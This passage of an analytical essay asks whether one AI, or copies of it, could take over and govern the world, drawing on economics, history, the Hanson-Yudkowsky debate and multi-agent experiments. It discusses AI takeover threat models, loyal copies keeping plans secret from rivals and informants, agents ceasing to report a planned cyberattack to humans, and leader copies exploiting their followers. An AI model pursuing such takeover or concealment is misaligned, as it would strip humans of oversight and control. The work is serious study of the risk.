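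A ruler can also create rival agencies and have each report on the other. He then has to pay for both and decide which to believe, and if they collude, he learns nothing. Dividing his army in this way makes him safer from a coup, but the army may fight less well against a foreign enemy. Competition can also encourage lying. When the Yongzheng emperor made officials compete to report newly reclaimed farmland, many filed false reports, and people had to pay tax on land that did not exist.

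Some rulers held officials' relatives hostage, as the Tokugawa shoguns did with the families of Japanese lords. This gives officials a reason not to rebel, but it does little to prevent petty theft, because few officials would expect the ruler to kill a child over a missing sack of grain. It doesn't always prevent rebellion either. The Chinese general An Lushan had a son at the emperor's court when he rebelled in 755. The emperor executed the son, and the war lasted another seven years.

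When rebellion spread across China in the 1850s, the Qing court gave up some of its control instead of supervising more closely. Provincial governors paid Beijing a fixed amount of silver each year and kept the rest of the tax revenue for their provinces, which gave them a reason to stop their subordinates from stealing it. Provincial militias defeated the largest rebellion, but the court never fully recovered the powers it had given away.

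### Separate agents with separate interests

All these costs arise only if subordinates can act on their own and want different things from the ruler. If an official gains nothing by cheating, G is zero, and so is the wage needed to keep him honest. AI subordinates that shared their superior's goals would gain nothing by cheating, so their superior could safely give the most important posts to the most capable.

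Among people, such agreement is rare, and a similar background does not produce it. The governors in Xu's study did worse under ministers from the same families and schools. Even identical ambitions are not enough, since two brothers who both want the throne are enemies because of it. To remove the problem, subordinates would have to want the same outcome as the ruler, including that he be the one to rule.

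## Whether copies of one AI avoid these costs

An AI could fill every post in an organisation with copies of itself. Copies that shared the AI's goals would have no reason to cheat or rebel. If they also shared its concepts and training, they should misread its orders less often than human subordinates would, so each level of command would carry out more of what the AI intended (Williamson's α would be closer to 1).

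### The argument for copies

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) gives the economic version of this reply. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any kind of mental work a person can. If AGIs loyal to one person did all the work, companies would avoid most of the coordination costs that now limit them but keep the savings from size, so they would grow much larger.

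Dai reasons that people with different aims cannot rely on each other to tell the truth. Suppose a monopolist makes a part for 2 and has two customers, one who values it at 10 and one who values it at 5. He earns 8 by charging 10 and selling to one customer, or 6 by charging 5 and selling to both. He charges 10, so the second customer goes without, even though the part is worth 3 more to him than it costs to make. The monopolist could sell to both if he knew what each would pay, but they have every reason to understate it. Copies with the same goals would have no reason to lie, so both would get the part. Dai argued that, in the limit, a single AGI controlling the whole economy would remove all such inefficiencies.

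Bostrom had made an argument similar to Dai's in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom added that "perfectly loyal parts" would help an AI keep long-range plans secret, because it would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman applied the idea to computer copies of human brains. He argued that copies willing to sacrifice themselves for their group could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power. Dai thought such groups would face a trade-off that an AGI could avoid. A group that copied the best person for each job would include many people with different values, while a group made up of copies of one person would do some jobs badly. Copies of an AGI could each learn a different job and "probably" keep the same values. Their values are less certain to stay the same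 if they learn by further training, which could change their goals as well as their skills.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that he had struggled in large companies because the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not because he disagreed with its aims. He said loyal AIs might have the same trouble. Dai replied with an arrangement from the economist Robin Hanson, in which each division runs like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only when divisions can gain by coordinating. A merger of loyal divisions should then do no worse than the separate companies did, because the chief executive can always leave them alone.

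But the merger also removes the competition that shows which companies are badly run. Dai suggested giving each division its own accounts and closing those that lose more than they contribute. That is harder when a division is the only supplier of something the others need, as Shah had imagined, and in a world run by one agent every division might be a sole supplier. The agent could set up rival divisions, but they would duplicate some work.

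Dai also expected competition between countries to favour putting one AGI in charge of everything. He acknowledged that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning about predicting the future from theory. He was also unsure whether shared values would be enough, because Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked Hanson what else gets in the way of coordination but received no answer.

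### Hanson and Yudkowsky on one AI or many

In 2008 Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether a single AI could gain enough of a lead to take over the world. They published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought that specialisation and trade made such a lead unlikely. He drew on his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which argues that people who write about the future tend to imagine self-sufficient groups, like the small tribes of our ancestors, even though specialisation made the modern world rich. Isolated groups are becoming more capable, but groups that trade remain far ahead.

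An AI project working alone has to make every advance itself, while its competitors can buy or copy advances from one another. Hanson expected AIs to improve mostly by accumulating many small pieces of knowledge, which favours the projects that share. A lone project could win only if progress depended on a few powerful insights that it kept secret. He also expected AIs to need property rights and other institutions to keep peace among themselves, so they would be reluctant to damage those institutions by exterminating humans.

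Hanson suggested that even highly automated factories might each specialise and send one another parts. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers specialise less than this would suggest. Information is extremely easy to send, yet a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing are probably each well suited to present conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew which way those conditions would change.

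Yudkowsky answered mainly that an AI with no concern for people and sole control of a decisive technology would take over if it gained more that way than by sharing and trading. As an illustration, he supposed that sharing and trading were worth 10 to it and taking over was worth 1,000. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight instead of trading, but he doubted that any one AI would get that far ahead.

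The drawback of unity that mainly worried Hanson was the war that might be needed to create it. A project that announced a plan to take over the world could provoke a serious conflict, especially if it had overestimated its strength. Yudkowsky replied that division has drawbacks too, because agents that can attack one another have to put a lot of resources into defence and will race to seize whatever nobody owns.

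Hanson's point about specialisation is a good reason to doubt that one AI could outgrow an economy it still depends on. But specialists do not need separate owners. An agent that already controlled the economy would control its specialists too, and could assign copies of itself to different jobs. The gains from trade therefore make a takeover harder, but they are not evidence that the world would be hard for one agent to govern.

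### What copying leaves

A new copy of an AI needs only a computer to run on, while a new employee needs years of education. Copies also have no competing career interests, provided their shared goal is about an outcome in the world and not about the particular copy pursuing it.

Copying does less to solve problems of information. A copy may start with everything the original knows, but the two then see different things. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that a single AI agent keeps the whole history of its work in one memory, while several agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. They cite earlier work in which agents' pictures of their situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. Copies could send each other their complete records, but in a group of a hundred, each would then have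 to read the work of 99 others on top of doing its own.

Copies that think alike can waste effort by duplicating work. If ten copies each pick one of ten jobs at random, they will cover between six and seven jobs on average. If they all reason identically from the same information, they will all choose the same job. Numbering the copies and assigning jobs by number would fix this simple case, but dividing the work is harder when nobody knows in advance what the jobs are.

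Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Sending a yes-or-no order by three routes cuts the error from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent only if the routes fail independently. If half of the errors instead come from a flaw that all the copies share, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and adding routes cannot bring that below 5 per cent. The chance of getting the order through ten steps intact falls from about 75 per cent to 55 per cent. Different people would be less likely to share a flaw, so a human organisation has an advantage here over a staff of copies.

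### Groups of present AI systems

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared a single AI agent with four kinds of group whose agents shared a task. They tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and their outputs went into a combined answer. A centralised group had a coordinator, a decentralised group let its agents talk directly to each other, and a hybrid group combined the two. Each configuration had the same total computing budget.

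Groups with a coordinator did best on financial analysis that could be split into parts, scoring up to 80.8 per cent above the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of group scored 39 to 70 per cent below the single agent. Groups also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used part of the budget.

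Errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups and 4.4 in groups with a coordinator, which could catch some errors before they reached the final answer. A superior can therefore correct errors as well as introduce them, but Williamson's model leaves out the correction.

Because the total computing was fixed, these results are better evidence of the harm done by dividing a task than of the benefit of having more workers. Each extra agent left less computing for the others, whereas an AI that conquered more territory would presumably gain more computers. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the results explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of new cases.

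In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) came closer to the arrangement Dai described. They trained one model to act as both a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents received the same reward, which depended on what the group achieved. The agents could send messages, share files and read a complete record of one another's work.

Eight specialists raised the score on a test of professional tasks from 21.4 to 37.0 per cent. On a test of mathematical proofs, one agent scored 23.8 per cent, four specialists scored 45.2 and eight scored 39.0. On one programming test, two specialists raised the score from 27.5 to 35.3 per cent, but eight lowered it to 23.5. Eight specialists were evidently too many for the last two tests, even though they shared the same goals.

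Much of the improvement came from extra computing. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as much as the eight-specialist group, it achieved about four fifths of the group's gain. When eight agents worked without communicating and a ninth run of the model chose the best of their answers, the chosen answers scored within a point of the group's on average. The group's clearest advantage was speed, since it took about a third of the single agent's estimated time.

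On a web research test, the eight separate agents scored 35.8 per cent, compared with 28.0 for the communicating group and 19.3 for the single agent. The copies' errors were not perfectly correlated, since copies that always made the same mistakes would have gained nothing from eight attempts. Their success also depended on a selector that could recognise a good answer.

Zarov and colleagues also measured the share of working time that agents spent on coordination. Suppose each channel between two agents takes a fraction c of each agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each spends c(n−1) of its time coordinating. If they communicate only through a hierarchy, there are n−1 channels, and agents spend an average of 2c(n−1)/n of their time coordinating.

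The measured share was 12 per cent for a chief executive with one specialist and 30 per cent for one with eight. If c is 0.12, the hierarchy formula predicts 21 per cent for the larger group, and the fully connected formula predicts 96 per cent. Zarov and colleagues fitted c to groups of every size and found that the hierarchy formula matched well, although the measured share in the largest groups was slightly higher than it predicted.

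In the hierarchy formula, the share of time spent coordinating never exceeds 2c, however many agents there are. If the formula held for much larger groups, a billion copies would spend only a slightly larger share of their time coordinating than nine do. But the formula gives an average, which can stay low while the agent at the top is overloaded. It also measures the time spent on messages, not how much of their meaning reaches the recipient.

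The agents found their own way to reduce this burden. As training went on, chief executives in software projects increased the share of lead engineers among their hires from about 1 to 11 per cent. These leads did much of the building themselves, and specialists read a lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The chief executive then looked at the other specialists' records 89 per cent less. Reading a subordinate's complete working record loses less information than relying on a human manager's summary, but the executive still could not follow everyone closely.

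Doubling the number of specialists increased the lines of code by only about a third overall, and by about 58 per cent in projects that allowed many approaches. Part of the shortfall comes from leaving the chief executive out of the count. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work.

The same experiments give some support to Bostrom's point about informants. In one test, other agents pressed the group to join a cyberattack. None joined, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to humans fell from 77 per cent early in training to zero by the end. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they did not test that explanation.

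### Copies with separate interests

Agents that run the same model can have different goals. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) placed 30 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in a game where each had its own payoff. An agent could work alone and lose 1 unit of payoff per round, or join a group that split this loss equally. Each follower also lost 0.6 units for giving up control, so joining was worthwhile only in groups of three or more.

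A group's leader could take 0.4 per round from any follower, who would then leave at the next opportunity, up to five rounds later. Larger groups save their members more money, but their leaders also lose less when a follower leaves. One departure raises the leader's share of the cost by 1/42 in a group of seven, but by only 1/870 in a group of 30. With these payoffs, the threat of losing one follower deters the leader only in groups of seven or fewer.

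Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of 20 periods each. In five of them, one agent began as leader of all 30 agents. Every simulation produced several centres at some point, and in 117 of the 200 periods there were at least two groups of three to seven members, but no arrangement lasted. Groups grew, in one case to 14 members, lost followers whom their leaders had exploited, and then formed again. In the simulations that began with a single leader, followers as a whole ended up worse off than if they had worked alone.

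Greater ability did not make the leaders more trustworthy. GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model than Luna, started new exploitation in 42 per cent of the situations that Luna's leaders had faced, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. It more often mentioned in its explanations that new followers would replace those who left.

Each copy in the game had its own payoff, unlike the instances of a unified superintelligence, so the loyalty condition applied to the copies much as it does to human officials. Leaders also had no way to stop exploited followers from leaving, so the game cannot show whether one agent could hold the others by force.

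Zarov and colleagues found that copies may fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. They trained agents on a shared reward and tested eight of them in a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a small certain payoff and a larger one that requires six players to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98 per cent early in training to 56 per cent at the end, and the agents increasingly wrote about the risk that others would choose the certain payoff. Copying did not remove mistrust by itself, because each agent still had to guess what the others would do.

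### From small groups to a superintelligence

In present AI systems, coordination takes time and groups can become too large, even when their members share a reward. This doesn't establish that the same problems would stop a superintelligence, partly because training can improve coordination. Avalon did better as a group of eight specialists than as a single agent on 12 of 16 tests. Two other models, which had not been trained to work in that arrangement, did worse as groups than alone on 12 of the 16. They may have done worse only because the group's tools were unfamiliar, so their results are weak evidence of what a better-trained system could do.

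According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematical proof. But Avalon's own measurements come from at most nine agents, too few to reveal the small differences in α that affect control of a world-sized hierarchy. After two steps, an α of 0.98 preserves 96 per cent of the chief's intentions and an α of 0.999 preserves 99.8 per cent. After the ten steps of a world-sized hierarchy, they preserve 82 and 99 per cent.

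## Dispersed knowledge and central planning

Copies of one AI might carry out orders almost perfectly, but something still has to decide which orders to give. Running an economy from the centre means deciding how much steel to make, where to send it and which towns most need a new road. Hayek claimed that no single mind can gather the knowledge these decisions require, which economists call the "knowledge problem". His claim grew out of an older dispute over whether a socialist state could plan production rationally.

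### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The dispute began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state owning every mine, factory and machine could not plan rationally. Nobody would buy or sell these things, so they would have no market prices, and planners could not compare the costs of different ways of producing something.

Suppose a railway can cross a mountain range through a tunnel, which takes 1,000 workers for a year and 5,000 tonnes of steel, or by a detour, which takes 600 workers for a year and 9,000 tonnes. The tunnel uses 400 more workers and saves 4,000 tonnes, so it is cheaper only if ten tonnes of steel are worth more than one worker's labour for a year. A private company can look up both prices. Planners who own all the steel can count it, but they cannot learn from the count how valuable it would be somewhere else.

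In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. Managers of state factories would take the board's prices as given and choose the cheapest way to produce. The board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up until supply matched demand. It would not need to know how any factory worked. Lange later thought a computer could do the job. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes his remark that it would solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market now "appears old-fashioned".

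Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued that plans like Lange's took for granted the knowledge that planners would find hardest to get. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Different people hold different pieces of it, and it changes from day to day. Prices let people benefit from this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Hayek also expected a planning board to change its prices too slowly, and to set them for broad classes of goods instead of specific items.

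Hayek accepted that a planner who already had all the relevant information would face only a problem of logic, as Davidson (2024) points out in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*. The case against planning therefore contains four objections: a planner may be unable to compute the plan, a planner may be unable to collect the data for it, people may have tacit knowledge that they cannot put into words, and some useful knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something new.

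### Computing the plan

The simplest kind of plan makes sure that industries produce enough for households and for one another. Let d be the list of quantities that households want, x the list of total outputs, and A a table showing how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other good. Then x = Ax + d, because total output has to cover what industries use up and what households receive. Solving for x gives

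x = (I − A)^(−1)d

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. Households want 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Producing 100 tonnes of each meets this demand. The coal industry uses 10 tonnes of the steel, the steel industry uses 50 tonnes of the coal, and the rest goes to households.

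A planner can also find the right targets by repeated correction. Households want 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, but producing those amounts uses up 5 tonnes of steel and 45 of coal, so the planner raises both targets to 95. Producing 95 tonnes of each uses up still more, so the targets rise to 99.5 for steel and 97.5 for coal, then to 99.75 for both, and so on towards 100.

In 1993, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell used this method to argue that computers had made detailed planning possible. Most goods need only a small number of inputs, so nearly all the entries in A are zero and the computer can skip them. With 12 million goods and 100 inputs for each, one round of correction takes 1.2 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) ran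 90 rounds for an invented economy of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

But this only balances a plan whose methods and targets somebody has already chosen. To choose between the tunnel and the detour, the planner can use linear programming, which finds the most valuable set of outputs that the available resources allow. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised it in 1939 after the plywood industry asked for help with planning, according to C4SS, an anarchist think tank. The solution includes a "shadow price" for each resource, which is how much one more unit would raise the plan's total value. Planners could use shadow prices to judge whether ten tonnes of steel were worth a year's labour. Mises was therefore wrong if he meant that only a market could produce such a number, although the calculation needs the data that Hayek said nobody had.

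Optimizing a plan also takes much more computing than balancing one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the time required in an essay on Soviet planning, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). With standard methods, the time grows roughly with the number of goods raised to the power of 3.5. The Soviet economy had about 12 million kinds of goods, and Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for that many in one second. But a plan must treat a tonne of coal in Siberia next winter as a different good from a tonne in Moscow today. If such distinctions multiply the number of goods by a thousand, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

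A computer a million times faster would reduce that to about nine hours. The estimate is also for a general method that ignores the structure of a real economy, where most decisions about Siberian coal have little effect on Moscow's bakeries. Shalizi (2012) explained in a follow-up that his calculation already allowed for a small error, but a ruler might accept a much rougher solution.

Espinosa (2022), in *The Political Economy of Complexity*, makes the stronger claim that planning involves a non-computable problem, one that no amount of computing power can solve. Even if that is true of finding a perfect plan, it doesn't rule out finding a good one, and markets don't produce perfect results either. Faster machines weaken the computing objection more than they weaken the other three.

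### Soviet planning in practice

For most of the period, Soviet planners had few computers and depended on hand calculation. For each important good, they drew up a balance sheet comparing expected supplies with the needs of industry and the population. When supplies and needs did not match, they changed a target, which upset the balances for other goods. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) calls the method "kind of a trainwreck". Planners did not have time to trace the effects of each change fully. In the example above, planners who stopped after one correction would order 95 tonnes of steel and then find that they needed 99.5.

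The data were bad, so better arithmetic would not have been enough. Said mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on modelling. Managers also had reasons to give false figures. A manager who admitted that his factory could produce more would get a higher target the next year, so managers hid capacity and asked for more materials than they needed.

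Soviet factory managers paid more attention to their targets than to their customers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), a review of Francis Spufford's historical novel *Red Plenty*, describes rewards for exceeding the plan and punishments that ranged from execution under Stalin to demotion in later years. A manager judged on quantity was better off making ten million defective products than slightly fewer good ones. But according to the review, the main problem was allocation, because even a good factory could not produce without the right supplies. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* describes how unwanted goods piled up in warehouses while people queued for others.

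In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to manage the Soviet economy, but the government refused to pay for it. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* estimates that it would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money. The Soviet record is therefore good evidence about planning with paper and dishonest reports, but not about planning with powerful computers and honest reports.

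The Soviet Union is also evidence that a state can plan badly and survive for a long time. Its central planning lasted for more than sixty years, during which the country defeated Germany, built nuclear weapons and put the first person into space.

### Hidden data and tacit knowledge

Collecting data has become much easier since Glushkov's time. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, point out that factory machines already transmit data about their operation, and phones record where people go and what they like. They think this seriously weakens Hayek's argument, but they consider the data still too unreliable for planning even a small economy. Errors about one stage of production spread to later stages, and people who want more resources will feed the system false information. They give the example of motorists who put mannequins in the passenger seat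 to use carpool lanes.

A unified superintelligence could avoid some of this by replacing factory managers with copies of itself, but it would still have to deal with people who hid their food or pretended to be ill.

Tacit knowledge is harder to collect, because even an honest person cannot report it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, said that studying the theory of the car could not replace a driver's skill. Machines can now drive cars because they can learn a skill from examples without anybody explaining it. Cosmos Institute accepts this but argues that driving is mostly seeing and moving. Its own example is a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something. She knows the town, has her own reputation at stake and chooses her questions as the conversation goes on.

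The bank manager's skill may well be harder to learn than driving, but the argument does not show that a machine could never learn it. An AI could put a copy of itself in the bank, where it would talk to customers and find out which loans failed, as the manager does. It might then be able to transfer that knowledge to other copies without putting it into words. People cannot do that, and Hayek assumed that nobody could.

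### When central control pays

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models when a headquarters should own the assets that local managers use, with a chain of cafés as an example. Contracts cannot cover every situation, so a manager's effort depends partly on what she would have left if she fell out with headquarters. She has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes if she owns her café, because that knowledge would still help her after a quarrel, whereas she would leave with nothing if headquarters owned it.

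The model uses two main quantities. The first, λ, is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. If λ is 2, her effort produces twice as much when headquarters runs her café together with others. The second, α, is local autonomy, the share of her effort's value that she could still get without headquarters. (It is unrelated to the α in Williamson's model.)

The parties divide their income by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which they could join the business. With two managers, the formula gives a weight of one sixth to what a manager produces with headquarters alone and one half to what she produces by herself. The remaining term covers everyone working together and is the same under central and local ownership. Let v be the value of a little extra effort when she and headquarters run only her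 café. The first two terms reward her effort with λv/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership, so central ownership gives her more reason to work hard if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so the whole business is better off under central ownership when this condition holds.

Hayek's argument changes the result so that local ownership is always better. Suppose only the local manager knows how to run her café, and she cannot pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a second café if it is working with only the first manager, so the multiplier λ disappears from the comparison. If AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, the earlier condition applies again.

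The last step allows for limited attention. With N assets, of which headquarters can process only K, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

Suppose there are 100 assets and α is 0.3. For central control to be worthwhile, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 1.3 if headquarters can process all 100 assets, but by about 13 if it can process only ten. AI could therefore make central control worthwhile by increasing K, the number of assets headquarters can process, even if the benefits of coordination stayed the same.

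For a million assets, the threshold is still about 1.3 if headquarters can process them all. In this model, having more assets does not favour local ownership as long as processing capacity grows in proportion. In reality, capacity may have to grow faster than the number of assets, because assets affect one another in many ways that the model leaves out.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can be better even when λ is below the threshold. One reason is that the condition ignores the extra investment by headquarters. The model also puts a headquarters with little capacity at a disadvantage by leaving out any gain from working with the managers of the other 90 assets, although a real headquarters could own those assets and let the managers run them.

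A staff of copies with shared goals would change the model more fundamentally. In the model, local ownership has an advantage because managers care about their own income. A copy that wanted the same outcome as headquarters would work just as hard without owning anything.

### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mainly from American retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to give away samples. Its co-founder said the company had taken decision-making away from the shops and that managers were there to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

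Larger chains have also taken over much of the market. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that companies that invest more in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff.

These examples show that a headquarters can collect and use knowledge that once belonged to shopkeepers, but they are weaker evidence that a whole economy can be planned. Walmart buys at prices it does not set alone, and it learns that it has stocked the wrong things when customers shop elsewhere. Davidson bases a general objection to planning on this dependence on outside markets. The objection comes from the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that a company can tell whether a division is wasteful only if an outside market sets a price for what the division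 makes. "One Big Firm" that owned everything would have no such prices, and Rothbard predicted that the result would be "complete economic chaos".

"Chaos" is too strong a word, given how long the Soviet economy lasted. Mises and Rothbard could reply that Soviet planners were able to look up prices in other countries. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign prices to consult. Unless it left some markets running, it would have to rely on shadow prices, which would be only as accurate as the data used to calculate them.

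Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several possible limits on centralisation. People may remain better at reading faces and at handling rare cases with little data, and some people's tastes are too unusual to predict. Signals take time to travel, so a local machine can sometimes act when a distant one would be too late. Laws may also require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first of these limits to matter less as AI improves. Laws and preferences would constrain a company, but not a conqueror willing to ignore them.

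### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The fourth objection is that even a planner who knew everything that anyone knows today would miss the wants that people discover only once they can buy a product. Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but the company launched it in 1979 because its co-founder Akio Morita believed in it. People discovered that they wanted one only after they could buy it, so no survey could have collected that knowledge beforehand.

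Davidson makes a similar point about everyday choices. Few people could say, without context, what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, because the answer depends on whether they are at an airport with a free fountain or have just walked five miles in the heat. He concludes that AI cannot replace entrepreneurs, because AI learns from past data while entrepreneurs act on opportunities that nobody else has noticed. He cites a 2023 study that found language models unable to generalise beyond their training data, but this is evidence about the models of the time, not about a superintelligence.

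Martinelli claims that planning is impossible in principle, whatever the technology, because computers and public managers can find ways to reach a goal they are given, but only individual people can set new goals for themselves, as entrepreneurs do. This argument depends on an assumption, which Martinelli makes in a footnote, that artificial general intelligence is impossible. It therefore gives no reason to think that such an AI could not plan an economy if somebody built one.

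Gmeiner and Harper have a better argument, because it would apply even to a very capable planner. A planning system has to detect departures from the plan and stop them, but a new business looks like one. They add that markets also waste a great deal. About 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They think markets still do better than planning because failing businesses lose money and close.

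An AI could make discoveries in the same way, by trying things. It could build a thousand portable tape players, see who used them, and stop if nobody did. But it would lack a second opinion. In a market economy, an inventor whose idea is turned down by one company can go to another or start one. In a world run by copies of one AI, if one copy wrongly rejected an idea, all the others might too. The AI could set aside resources for ideas it thought were bad, but it would still have to choose which of them to try.

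### A planner that wins in simulation

The benchmark by Fernández Salguero tested a planner and two kinds of market in the same invented economies, each with 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. One market let firms adjust their output as prices changed, and the other added stronger protection against shocks. A program gave each system a loss score, where lower was better, based on eleven kinds of failure, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution.

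The planner won every time. In the first ten economies, its average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the protected one. In five more, its average loss was 0.11, and the markets again averaged 0.31 and 0.27. A search program found no conditions in which the planner would lose, and the planner also won in 100 additional economies.

Fernández Salguero nevertheless warns against treating this as evidence that planning is better. The program assigned firms to industries at random, which left about 40 per cent of industries in a typical economy with no firm. No firm could move into an empty industry, however high the price rose, whereas the planner supplied every industry. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero before the test began. Only the planner had a rule for protecting essential supplies, which were part of the score.

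The benchmark also gave the planner most of the knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could collect. The planner had data on every industry's inputs and capacity and a summary of local conditions, and it estimated demand to within about 3 per cent. The benchmark therefore shows that a planner with good data can compute a workable plan, which Hayek had not denied.

### Serving people and ruling them

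Everyone in this debate judged planning by how well it would serve the population. Hayek described the problem as using resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Under Martinelli's even higher standard, a planner making cars for a town of 1,000 people has to give each resident exactly what they would have chosen in a free market.

A conqueror may not care what people would have chosen. If it wants 500 identical cars, it needs to know how to make them but not who would have preferred a bicycle. An AI that wanted only computers and power stations could ignore most of what people know about their own wants. It would still need to know about production, such as which mine was flooding and which machine was about to break, and to discover better methods. But it would have far fewer goals to balance, much like the governments that directed steel and labour into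 weapons during the Second World War.

A ruler could also stay in charge without planning the economy. It could let people make, buy and sell most things for themselves, then tax them and take what it needed. Hayek's argument would give it a good reason to do so.

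## Limits on what one controller can predict and regulate

A ruler that left the economy to markets would still have to deal with epidemics, revolts, failed harvests and new weapons. Two arguments suggest that nobody could do this for the whole world, and neither depends on human weakness. The first is that a controller needs as many different responses as there are problems that require them. The second is that even a perfect mind could predict events only a short time ahead.

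### Matching disturbances with responses

The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby called his version of the first argument the law of requisite variety. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he described a game in which one player picks a row of a table, and the other sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet. The first player stands for whatever disturbs a system, and the second stands for a regulator trying to keep it steady.

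Suppose the regulator wants to keep a building at 20 degrees, and the temperature depends on the weather and on what the regulator does:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Mild | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Hot | 40 | 30 | 20 |

A regulator with all three responses can always reach 20 degrees. Without cooling, the lowest temperature it can reach in hot weather is 30 degrees, so the building has two possible temperatures. If heating is its only response, the building has three possible temperatures.

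In general, if no column contains the same outcome twice, r disturbances and c responses produce at least r/c different outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, and so at most c times in the table, which means that covering all r rows takes at least r/c outcomes. Ashby measured variety by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

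Here V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. Variety is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A regulator with 64 possible responses (6 bits) that faces 1,024 possible disturbances (10 bits) cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 16 (4 bits).

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) point out in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* that meeting this condition does not guarantee success, because a regulator with enough responses can still choose the wrong one. The law also counts only disturbances that need different responses. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner needs only two drinks, because two of the guests drink sherry and the third drinks gin. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the more extreme example of a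 bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often.

To apply the law to the world, suppose each of eight billion people can do one of two things, and each choice needs its own response. The number of possible combinations is 2 to the power of eight billion, but the variety is only eight billion bits, or one gigabyte, which fits on a phone. Choosing and carrying out the right responses would be much harder than storing them. But if people's choices are independent, doubling the population only doubles the variety the ruler needs. The law therefore gives no reason to expect the cost of governing each person to rise with population, as the economic argument against a world ruler requires.

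### How much one head can coordinate

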